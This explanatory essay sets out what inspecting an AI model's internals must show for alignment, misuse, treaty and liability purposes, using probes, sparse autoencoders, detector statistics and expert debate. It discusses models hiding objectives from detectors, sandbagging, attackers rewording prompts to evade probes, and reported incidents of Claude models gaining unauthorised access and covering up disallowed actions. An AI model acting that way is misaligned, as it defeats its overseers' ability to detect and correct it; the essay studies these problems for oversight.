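# What inspecting an AI model must achieve for alignment, misuse, treaty and liability purposes

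## What is model inspection, and why do people expect it to help with several risks at once?

Model inspection means examining an AI model's internals, alone or together with its behaviour, to support a claim about the model, such as that it has no hidden objective or that a certain part of a prompt led to a certain answer. Most of its tools come from interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. Researchers call a method white-box if it uses the internals and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs. Ordinary testing, in which someone types in prompts and grades the replies, is black-box.

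### Why a trained network is opaque

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. A large model has many billions of weights, which set how strongly each of the network's simple units, called neurons, affects neurons in later layers. When a user types a sentence, the program turns the words into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer according to the weights, and ends with a probability for each word that could come next. The intermediate results are called activations. The network computes new activations for each word it processes, using the same weights for every user and question.

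A model gets its weights from training, not from a programmer. The weights start as random values. The network then predicts the next word in a very large body of text, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds reward the kinds of answer the developer prefers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a model summarises a financial document, no programmer has written a corresponding function, and nobody can say precisely why the model chose one word over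 another.

Researchers call neural networks opaque because their weights and activations do not show people why the networks act as they do. Even the developer, who has every weight and can record every activation, sees only lists of numbers.

The obvious approach is to examine neurons one at a time and see what activates each. This worked to a degree in early image models. Amodei recounts that researchers found a neuron for cars, which drew on neurons that responded to wheels lower down in the picture. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together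 mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, but ten thousand make about fifty million, and a real combination can involve far more than two neurons.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread the early evidence on how bad the jumble is. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimated that roughly 90% of units have one main job. The AI commentator Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but partly overstated, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of earlier estimates. Even if Cammarata is right, a catalogue of what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain a particular answer, let alone a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances. Amodei concedes that even if his own company's catalogues identified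 every concept in a model, someone would still have to work out how to use them.

### Four ways of reading a network

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. The researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations at some layer, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's example is a network of three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the text is about cats. To classify a new text, the probe multiplies its activations by those three numbers and adds the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 give about 0.67, so the text is probably about cats, while activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 give 0.08, so it probably isn't. The procedure is the same for deception or requests for weapons, given labelled examples to train on. A probe takes very little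 compute to run, but it detects only the property it was trained to detect. It can also pick up information in the activations that has no effect on what the model does next, which is why Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from a probe's success.

A sparse autoencoder can find properties that researchers have not named in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few items from a very long list. These items, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. People, or another AI system, label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers artificially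 increased its activation, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, which is fair evidence that the label was right. Many labels have weaker support. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" and that might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. Different teams looking for features in the same model also found different sets.

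Features show which concepts are present in a model. A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour, and it shows how one feature leads to another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A researcher can test this interpretation by altering one step and checking whether the answer changes. As of April 2025, Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a single model to contain millions.

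The newest tools put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a set of activations into a short English description. The other reconstructs the activations from that description alone, and both copies get a greater reward for a closer match. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being in a test, but the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

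Such a sentence is easy to read, which makes it easy to trust too much. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the training directly rewards a faithful explanation, one that names what caused the output, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. A related technique from the same company, the Jacobian lens, returns single words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to pick out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not they appear in its output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each of these internal patterns is linked to one particular word. Researchers can directly test whether a pattern affects the output. In an experiment reported in The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, they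 replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern helped produce the answer.

### How to score a detector

Examples like these show that a reading can be right, but not how often. Measuring that requires counting, and we need some terms to describe the counts.

Suppose a probe for deception gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Someone has to choose the score above which the probe flags an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three deceptive answers and one of the three honest ones. Its detection rate, the share of true cases it flags, is 67%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the detection rate to 100% and leaves the false-positive rate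 at 33%. At 0.75, the false-positive rate is zero and the detection rate is 67%.

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The six answers above form nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

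A test can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If one harmless case in a hundred scores above every true case, and the rest score below every true case, the AUROC is 0.99. But a system that handles millions of conversations a day may need a false-positive rate under 1%, and any threshold high enough to achieve that would miss every true case.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the cases tested. Suppose a test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% is run on 10,000 conversations, ten of which are harmful. It flags nine of the harmful conversations and about a hundred of the harmless ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alarms are false. On a laboratory set in which half the conversations are harmful, 99% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Published results often come from such balanced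 sets, and their figures do not apply to ordinary use unless they are adjusted for the base rate.

How much a clean test result shows also depends on how common the problem is and how often the test detects it. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that a test finds half of those and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 5%. To support an absence claim, the claim that a model does not have some property, a test needs a high detection rate for that property. Nobody knows how common hidden objectives are in commercial models.

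### One cause behind several risks

Much of the current hope for inspection rests on Amodei's argument, in a 2025 essay, that many of the risks of AI are ultimately consequences of opacity. He begins with misalignment, in which models act in harmful ways that their makers did not intend. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict such behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. Questioning the model helps little if it may be deceptive, and he compares this to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He adds that opacity also prevents anyone from proving the danger. Nobody has caught a model planning for power in a realistic setting, so people who fear this behaviour and people who doubt it both argue from theory, and he says he sympathizes with both.

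Amodei then applies the argument to misuse. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and at present the only way to find one is by trial and error. He suggests that if developers could inspect a model's internals, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also mentions a legal barrier to using AI. Where the law requires an explanation for a decision, as in mortgage assessments, a lender cannot use a model that offers none.

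If the risks share a cause, one remedy might address them all. Amodei calls that remedy a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. It would also show the model's general strengths and gaps. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. Amodei adds that developers must not train the model to produce good scans, because the scan would then stop being independent evidence about the model. As a first step, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

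Amodei gives two somewhat different dates for when interpretability might become reliable. In an April 2025 essay, he bets that it will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also says Anthropic's goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He explains the hurry by the speed of AI progress, since he thought enormously capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The goal doesn't include a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a list of the problems that count, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had met it. Some in the field, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, doubt that interpretability can ever be that reliable.

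In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to audit new models before release, looking inside them for evidence of deception, scheming and power-seeking. He argued that developers could in principle use inspection to learn what a model would do in situations they cannot recreate in tests, just as opening a watch that ticks normally can reveal a part that will soon fail.

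The company's commitments with target dates are more modest. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic committed to two steps by 1 October 2026. It would include interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, which check a model's behaviour and propensities, and it would validate its methods on models that it had deliberately misaligned. On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of the assessments and that evidence from it appears in all recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The company had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 goal of detecting most problems, which is much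 harder to achieve than using interpretability in assessments.

Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post of 3 December. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months, chiefly monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on inspection generally. First, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less than it used to. Second, Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators then needed to know why.

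Amodei's 2025 essay proposes restricting chip exports to China to gain time for interpretability to mature. It does not discuss arms control, but its argument extends easily to treaties. If a scan could reveal what a model will do, a state might use one to check whether a rival is keeping its promises.

People want to inspect models for four purposes. A developer wants to catch a deceptive model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. A developer or regulator wants evidence that the safeguards against misuse will hold when determined attackers look for jailbreaks. A state that has agreed with a rival to limit AI wants to verify that the rival is keeping the agreement. After a harm, a court, an investigator or the injured person wants to know what caused the model to act as it did.

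## On what points do the four demands differ?

A developer, a regulator, a rival state and a court could run the same probe on the same model but need different things from the probe. Their demands differ on five points: what the inspector claims, who is trying to defeat the inspection, how harmful each kind of error is, who needs convincing, and when the inspection takes place.

| | Alignment | Misuse | Treaty | Liability |
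|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model has no hidden objective | No input defeats the safeguard | The other state is keeping the agreed rules | This cause produced this harm |
| Opponent, and what the opponent controls | The model: its own behaviour, perhaps some of its activations | Users: what they type, and how often | A state: the weights, the machines and the records | The other party: the choice of explanation |
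| Cost of errors | A miss is much worse than a false alarm | One miss can be grave, but false alarms are far more numerous | Both are serious: a miss may give the rival a lead, a false accusation may end the agreement | About equal in a civil claim for money |
| Who needs convincing | The developer, then perhaps a regulator | The developer and a regulator | A rival government | A judge or jury |
| When | Before release, and again after further training | During every conversation | Repeatedly, for as long as the agreement lasts | After the harm |

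### Claims and opponents

An alignment inspection has to support the claim that the model has no hidden objective. Ordinary testing cannot do this, because a model that hides an objective whenever it is under test gives the same answers as a model that has no such objective (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*). Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model has some capability, or that its bias stays within bounds, but not that it is free of deception. The opponent is the model itself, which controls what it writes and possibly some of its own activations, while the developer holds the weights and can repeat a test as often as it likes.

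The misuse claim, also a negative one, is that nothing a user can type will defeat the safeguard. A single working jailbreak refutes it. The opponent is a person who can rephrase a request many times and learn from each refusal, but who normally cannot see the model's internals. If the developer publishes the weights, that limit disappears, and anyone who runs a copy can also leave out the probe. The safeguard can fail even if the model is not deceptive, since a model with no hidden objective may still give dangerous help to someone who has tricked it.

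A treaty claim concerns the conduct of a state, and any one model is only part of the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets the goal of verifying that large-scale AI development and deployment comply with rules on models, data and code. Checks on a country's public AI products would miss systems it keeps private, such as those for disinformation or cyberattacks. The state controls the weights, machines and records, so it could show inspectors a harmless model and run a different one elsewhere.

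Nuclear inspectors have long had to plan for tricks of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its Safeguards Glossary (2022) lists ways of hiding a diversion. A state may borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, which is more than any jailbreaker has.

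In a liability case, the claim to be proved is that a particular cause produced a particular harm. Nobody has to show what the model would do with other inputs. Many things are true of a network when it produces a harmful answer, and each party's main tactic against the other is to pick out those that help its case. The injured person's expert may blame a flaw in training, and the developer's expert may blame an odd instruction from the business that deployed the model. Both may be describing something real. The developer will often have an advantage because it holds the weights and may hold the only complete logs.

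### Errors, audiences and timing

If an alignment inspection misses a deceptive model, the developer may release it to millions of people. A false alarm leads to an investigation and perhaps a late release. A company releases few models in a year, so it can investigate every alarm and should set a low threshold for raising one.

A misuse filter runs on every conversation, so it needs a different balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, its main commercial model, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose a threshold for the probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and twenty-five times as heavily as the false-positive rate on harmless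 security questions that resemble attacks. They did this because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt.

Google DeepMind gives the false-positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, but this still treats a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives ten million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. One percentage point on the false-positive rate is then about 100,000 wrongly flagged prompts, while one percentage point on the miss rate is a single attack. With a weight of ten to one, missing one attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. The company can therefore care a great deal about attacks and still need a very low false-positive rate.

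In a treaty both errors are serious. Nuclear inspectors raise a false alarm when they conclude that material is missing and it is not. According to the IAEA's glossary, the probability of this is generally set very low, for example at 1%. A missed diversion could let a state build a bomb. When one private party sues another for money, American courts are unusual in considering a wrong verdict for the defendant about as bad as a wrong verdict for the claimant, so the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

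The people who need convincing also start from very different levels of trust. A developer that inspects its own model trusts its own staff and computers, so it can act on a method that only its engineers understand. A rival government trusts none of these, and the inspected state will limit what inspectors see to protect its trade and military secrets. Even commercial auditors rarely have to assume this much dishonesty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use four AI Assurance Levels to grade confidence in an audit of an AI company. They reserve the highest level for audits that can rule out materially significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. In court, the judge or jury may have no technical training, and the other side will hire an expert to attack the method.

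Timing affects which methods are practical. A developer can spend days on an alignment inspection before release. A misuse filter has to work while the user waits, which favours probes because they read activations the model has already computed. After a harm, investigators may have months and can rerun the model with parts of the input removed, if the developer kept that version and the exact input.

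Treaty inspectors have to find a violation early enough for someone to respond. The stated objective of nuclear safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, examined the deadlines then in force, which ran from one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium to a year for material that needed much more processing. A state that already had plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal might need only seven to ten days to make finished weapon components. Cochran therefore thought a month was too long to catch the state before it finished and too short for diplomatic pressure to stop it. An AI treaty would have a similar problem. A state can copy a forbidden model once it has been trained, so inspectors would want to detect the training run and not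 only the finished model.

### One detector in four uses

To see how much these differences matter, suppose we could train a version of the same detector for each use, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

Those figures are good by present standards. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite earlier work in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the *Telling FIBS* experiment, the researchers already knew which goal to ask about, but a developer inspecting a new model does not.

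**Alignment.** Suppose that 500 of 10,000 models are deceptive. The detector flags 475 of them and 95 of the 9,500 honest models, so about five in six alarms are correct. It clears 25 deceptive models and 9,405 honest ones, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 5% to 0.27% (25 in 9,430). For many purposes that would be good evidence.

The calculation assumes that a deceptive model does nothing to avoid detection, but a clean result looks the same to the developer whether or not the model conceals its deception. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 50%, the detector clears 250 deceptive models, and the chance that a cleared model is deceptive is 2.6%, nearly ten times as high as without concealment. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, that chance stays at 5% and the developer learns nothing from the inspection.

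To know which case applies, researchers would have to measure the detection rate on models that are trying to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples to do so. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Much of the behavior that researchers can produce in a laboratory may be simpler. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably responding to a cue, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A detector could find 95% of such models and a much smaller share of strategic deceivers. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Smith and colleagues consider that approach valuable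 but not sufficient on its own.

**Misuse.** In the example service, 100 of the ten million daily queries are harmful. The detector catches 95 of them and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is correct. Refusing every flagged query would turn away about 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones.

If a second detector with the same rates checked every flagged query and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, only about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and the service would still catch 90 of the 100 harmful queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's production safeguards work on this principle. A probe that takes little compute screens each exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger check instead of refusing them. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, against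 0.38% for the previous generation. On ten million exchanges, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. If only 100 of the exchanges were harmful, nearly all of the 5,000 would still be false alarms, but a company might tolerate that many.

The detection rate also overstates the protection here, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>) and 90% after 45. The failed attempts all raise alarms, so the company could in principle close the attacker's account, but it would first have to find those alarms among 100,000 false ones.

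Real attempts are not independent. A wording that fails may fail every time, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. Attackers also learn, which lowers the detection rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed about 9% of ordinary short attack prompts, but 42% of such prompts after another model had rewritten them to disguise the request. With a 42% miss rate, and still assuming independence, an attacker would have a 67% chance of evading the probe at least once in two attempts.

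Suppose a treaty bans models trained to carry out cyberattacks, and inspectors use a detector to recognise them. A state that wants to cheat will study the detector and alter its model until the detection rate falls to, say, 20%. Repeated inspections might make up for this if their results were independent. With a 20% chance of success each, ten independent inspections would have a 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, chance of finding the violation at least once.

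However, inspections are not independent if the same trick defeats all of them. If the state has found a change to the weights that hides the forbidden training from this detector, the tenth inspection will fail for the same reason as the first, and the overall chance of detection stays close to 20%. If the state shows inspectors a substitute model each time, the chance is lower still. The IAEA's glossary makes a similar distinction for measurements. Random errors tend to cancel out when inspectors repeat a measurement, but a systematic error stays the same each time. To gain much from ten inspections, the inspectors would need methods that fail for different reasons.

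Repeating inspections also adds false alarms. If the false alarm rate is 1% per inspection, a state that keeps every rule has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over ten inspections. Nuclear inspectors do not treat every anomaly as proof of a violation, because a broken seal or a gap in camera footage does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. The IAEA settles the question by verifying the material itself. An AI treaty would need a comparable second step, and it is not obvious what inspectors would verify in place of nuclear material.

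**Liability.** Suppose a model tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. The patient claims that a flaw in the model's training caused the answer, and the developer blames instructions added by a clinic. This version of the detector flags answers caused by a training flaw. If the other evidence leaves the two explanations equally likely, a positive reading raises the chance of a training flaw to 95 in 96, or about 99%. The patient only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so in principle the reading is enough to prove it.

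The figure depends on where the rates came from. Researchers can measure them only on cases where they know the cause, usually because they planted it. The 95% and the 1% describe those cases, but the court is asking about one answer given to one patient. The clinic's instructions may have been unlike anything in the test set, or the flaw and the instructions may have produced the answer together, which the detector cannot report. A high rate on the test cases is a reason to take the reading seriously, but it does not show that the detector is right this time. A direct test on the case itself could give stronger evidence. If the developer removes the clinic's instructions and the model still recommends the dose, that counts against the developer's explanation, whatever the detector's average record.

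The even odds are an assumption too. If the other evidence put the chance of a training flaw at only 5%, the same reading would raise it to 83%. A party that can choose its explanation can also choose how many to test. An expert who tries 20 false explanations, each with an independent 1% chance of a positive reading, has an 18% chance of getting at least one. With 69, the chance is one half. To allow for this, a court would need to know how many explanations the expert had tried.

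### Why the demands do not form a ladder

Seth and Sankarapu rank an inspector's access on a single scale, which runs from the model's behaviour, through documents and partial access to its internals, to full access and finally to arrangements embedded in the state. This works for access because a higher level generally lets an inspector do more. The four demands do not fit a single scale in the same way. Although the treaty has the strongest opponent, a method good enough for a treaty is not necessarily good enough for the other three purposes.

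One demand includes another only if meeting the first always meets the second. Error rates alone can prevent this for alignment and misuse, as two more invented detectors show. The first finds 99.9% of true cases and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It is excellent for alignment, provided that concealment does not defeat it, because a clean result lowers the chance of deception from 5% to about one in 18,000. As a misuse filter, however, it would raise 500,000 false alarms a day. The second finds only 50% of true cases but has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It is a reasonable first layer of defence against misuse, because it would stop half of the harmful queries and raise only about 1,000 false alarms a day. For alignment, a clean result would lower the chance of deception only from 5% to 2.6%.

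Differences in what inspectors must prove matter more, because better error rates do not remove them. If inspectors could prove beyond doubt that a state had trained no model above an agreed size, they would fully meet the treaty's demand, even against an opponent with billions to spend. But they would not know whether the state's permitted models deceive their developers or resist jailbreaks, or why one of them gave a patient bad advice. If the treaty instead banned deceptive models, the treaty and alignment demands would overlap, and inspectors would have to prove that no such model existed, even if a model was deceiving them and the state was cheating. That would be harder than either inspection alone, and it would still not stop users from misusing a model that had passed.

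Meeting the demands of the other uses does not meet the treaty's either. A misuse filter works only if the company that runs the model leaves it switched on, and a treaty inspector cannot assume that kind of good faith. An explanation that satisfies a court may be correct about one answer but not apply to the next. Even an alignment inspection that proved a model had no hidden objective would rule out only one possible cause of the patient's injury, and the court would still have to decide between the training flaw and the clinic's instructions.

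## What would inspection have to show to clear a model that may be deceiving its testers?

Before clearing a model for release, a developer needs evidence that the model has no hidden objective. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a capable deceptive model can behave well whenever someone might be watching. Faking its internal processes seems much harder, so an inspector should trust the internals over the behaviour.

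Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to agree with Amodei that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He also thought it was the only realistic path, which Amodei does not explicitly claim. In May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had given up both views. He still agrees that good behaviour proves little, but he objects that people who argue for interpretability on these grounds examine the flaws of behavioural tests closely and then assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws.

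### Are the internals better evidence?

Nanda accepts that models can already tell when someone is testing them, but he thinks testers have more tricks than the argument accounts for. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can edit this text so that the model seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. They can put the same questions to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. They can also train the model further to be more forthcoming, or give it false beliefs that tempt it to reveal itself.

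Another researcher doubted that these methods would work as well outside the laboratory. Experimenters do little to polish what their test models write, whereas companies train commercial models heavily to sound friendly. That training could teach a model to say nice things whatever its aims, and its activations might then reveal those aims more reliably than its words. Nanda agreed in principle but replied that he had picked methods he thought could still work after such training. Only experiments on commercial models could show whether they do.

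Faking internals may well be harder than faking behaviour, but internals are still poor evidence if the inspector cannot read them. Nanda's main objection is that the tools make mistakes, which would be true even if no model ever tried to fake its internals. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations only approximately, and the part it loses could be what the inspector needs. Researchers know what a tool should find when they have planted an objective themselves, but they have no independent record of what a commercial model is computing, so they struggle to tell a correct reading from a plausible one.

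Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He says his argument does not depend on the figure, but it helps in working out what a developer would have to demonstrate. If one detector had to meet the standard alone, it could miss at most one deceptive model in a thousand. To establish that with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 deceptive models and catch every one, because a detector that misses one in a thousand still has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 (0.999<sup>3000</sup>). Those models would also have to deceive in the way a real deceptive model would, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples.

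Several safeguards together could reach the standard more easily than one alone. Three that each fail one time in ten would stop 99.9% of catastrophes if their failures were independent. Nanda wants interpretability for roughly this purpose, as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. But he doubts that any combination will be highly reliable against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still thinks a combination is worth building, because less powerful systems will come first and could also be very dangerous.

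Neither Amodei nor Nanda thinks that present tools can reliably clear a model, and they disagree mainly about whether future tools will be able to. Amodei bets that they will within five to ten years of his 2025 essay. Nanda thinks it generally implausible that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations, and he expects that to stay true however much human researchers improve their tools. He is not very sure of this, and he makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research.

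They may also have different standards in mind. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to detect "most model problems". A scan that found 90% of them would arguably meet that goal, but it would miss a hundred times as many as Nanda's figure allows.

### How much of a model would an inspector have to understand?

An inspector might explain nearly all of a network and find nothing wrong. Nanda asks how the inspector would know that the rest is harmless, and whether the explained share would have to be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Just 0.1% of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be 30,000 features, and the circuit that Amodei gives as an example, which leads from Dallas to Austin, needs only a few.

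One researcher proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. Someone who understands 99.9% of the model could run only that part, which would remove any such mechanism in the other 0.1%. The reduced model might be somewhat less capable than the original but still good enough to do research, or to supervise the original while people worked to understand the rest.

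A second researcher accepted the logic but thought the field was very far from being able to use it. As far as they knew, no explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the small piece of a model it covered.

Another objection concerned what counts as "understanding" the reduced model. An inspector might have a label for every feature, but the exact strength of a feature can carry information that its label leaves out. For example, a feature labelled "cat" might have a value of 0.71 in some texts and 0.72 in others, and a later part of the network might respond to the difference. The reduced model would reproduce that difference faithfully, so it could also reproduce the deception it was supposed to exclude. A stricter definition of understanding might deal with this, but thousands of rules that each make sense might still combine into behaviour that nobody expected. The objector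 put the chance that a superintelligent system could hide something from the inspector at more than 0.1%, which is more than a 99.9% standard permits, but worried more about whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

One good observation can show that a model has a property. If it writes a working cyberattack, it has that ability, and if testers catch it lying to protect a goal, they have found deception, even if they ran no other tests. When testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on where they looked and whether they would have recognised the property if they had seen it.

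A search can fail even when the searchers know what they are looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs in which Claude also had internet access. When staff went through those in August, they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four incidents had left a written record, but a hidden objective might not, and the inspector would not know in advance what it looked like.

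In their table of claim types, Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence unnecessary where behavioural tests are enough, such as for showing that a model has a capability, but necessary for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. The table has no row for the absence of a capability, but they include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that cannot be verified from behaviour. A model that can do something dangerous may deliberately fail the test for it, which researchers call sandbagging.

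Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. Such a claim can still be true. One of their examples comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but does not define how accurate the interpretation must be. A company could satisfy a loose reading with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Seth and Sankarapu argue that, because of superposition, such a map gives no grounds for the strong claim that anyone has interpreted the output correctly.

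Internal evidence can be fragile for the same reasons. They consider interpretability necessary for these claims but not yet sufficient. Outsiders rarely have access to the weights. If a probe detects no deception, inspectors still have to show that it would have detected deception in this particular model.

It matters that a claim can be checked, because a developer usually has to convince somebody else. In the discussion of Nanda's reply, an AI control researcher doubted that a developer who had found a deceptive model could persuade other people of it without behavioural evidence. (AI control is the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to defeat them.) Most engineers can recognise sabotage in a transcript of a model damaging code. To accept a high probe score as evidence of deception, they have to trust the probe, the examples used to train it and the company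 that ran it. Persuading them with a low score that a model is not deceptive is even harder, because they also have to believe that the probe misses very little.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument against behavioural evidence is strongest when a model hides its objective perfectly, because only such a model leaves the same record as an honest one. But a clean record does count in favour of a model that is bad at hiding. A developer can therefore support an absence claim with behavioural tests if it also shows that the model could not have kept up the pretence. Anthropic relies on this kind of argument.

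### What Anthropic claims about its own models

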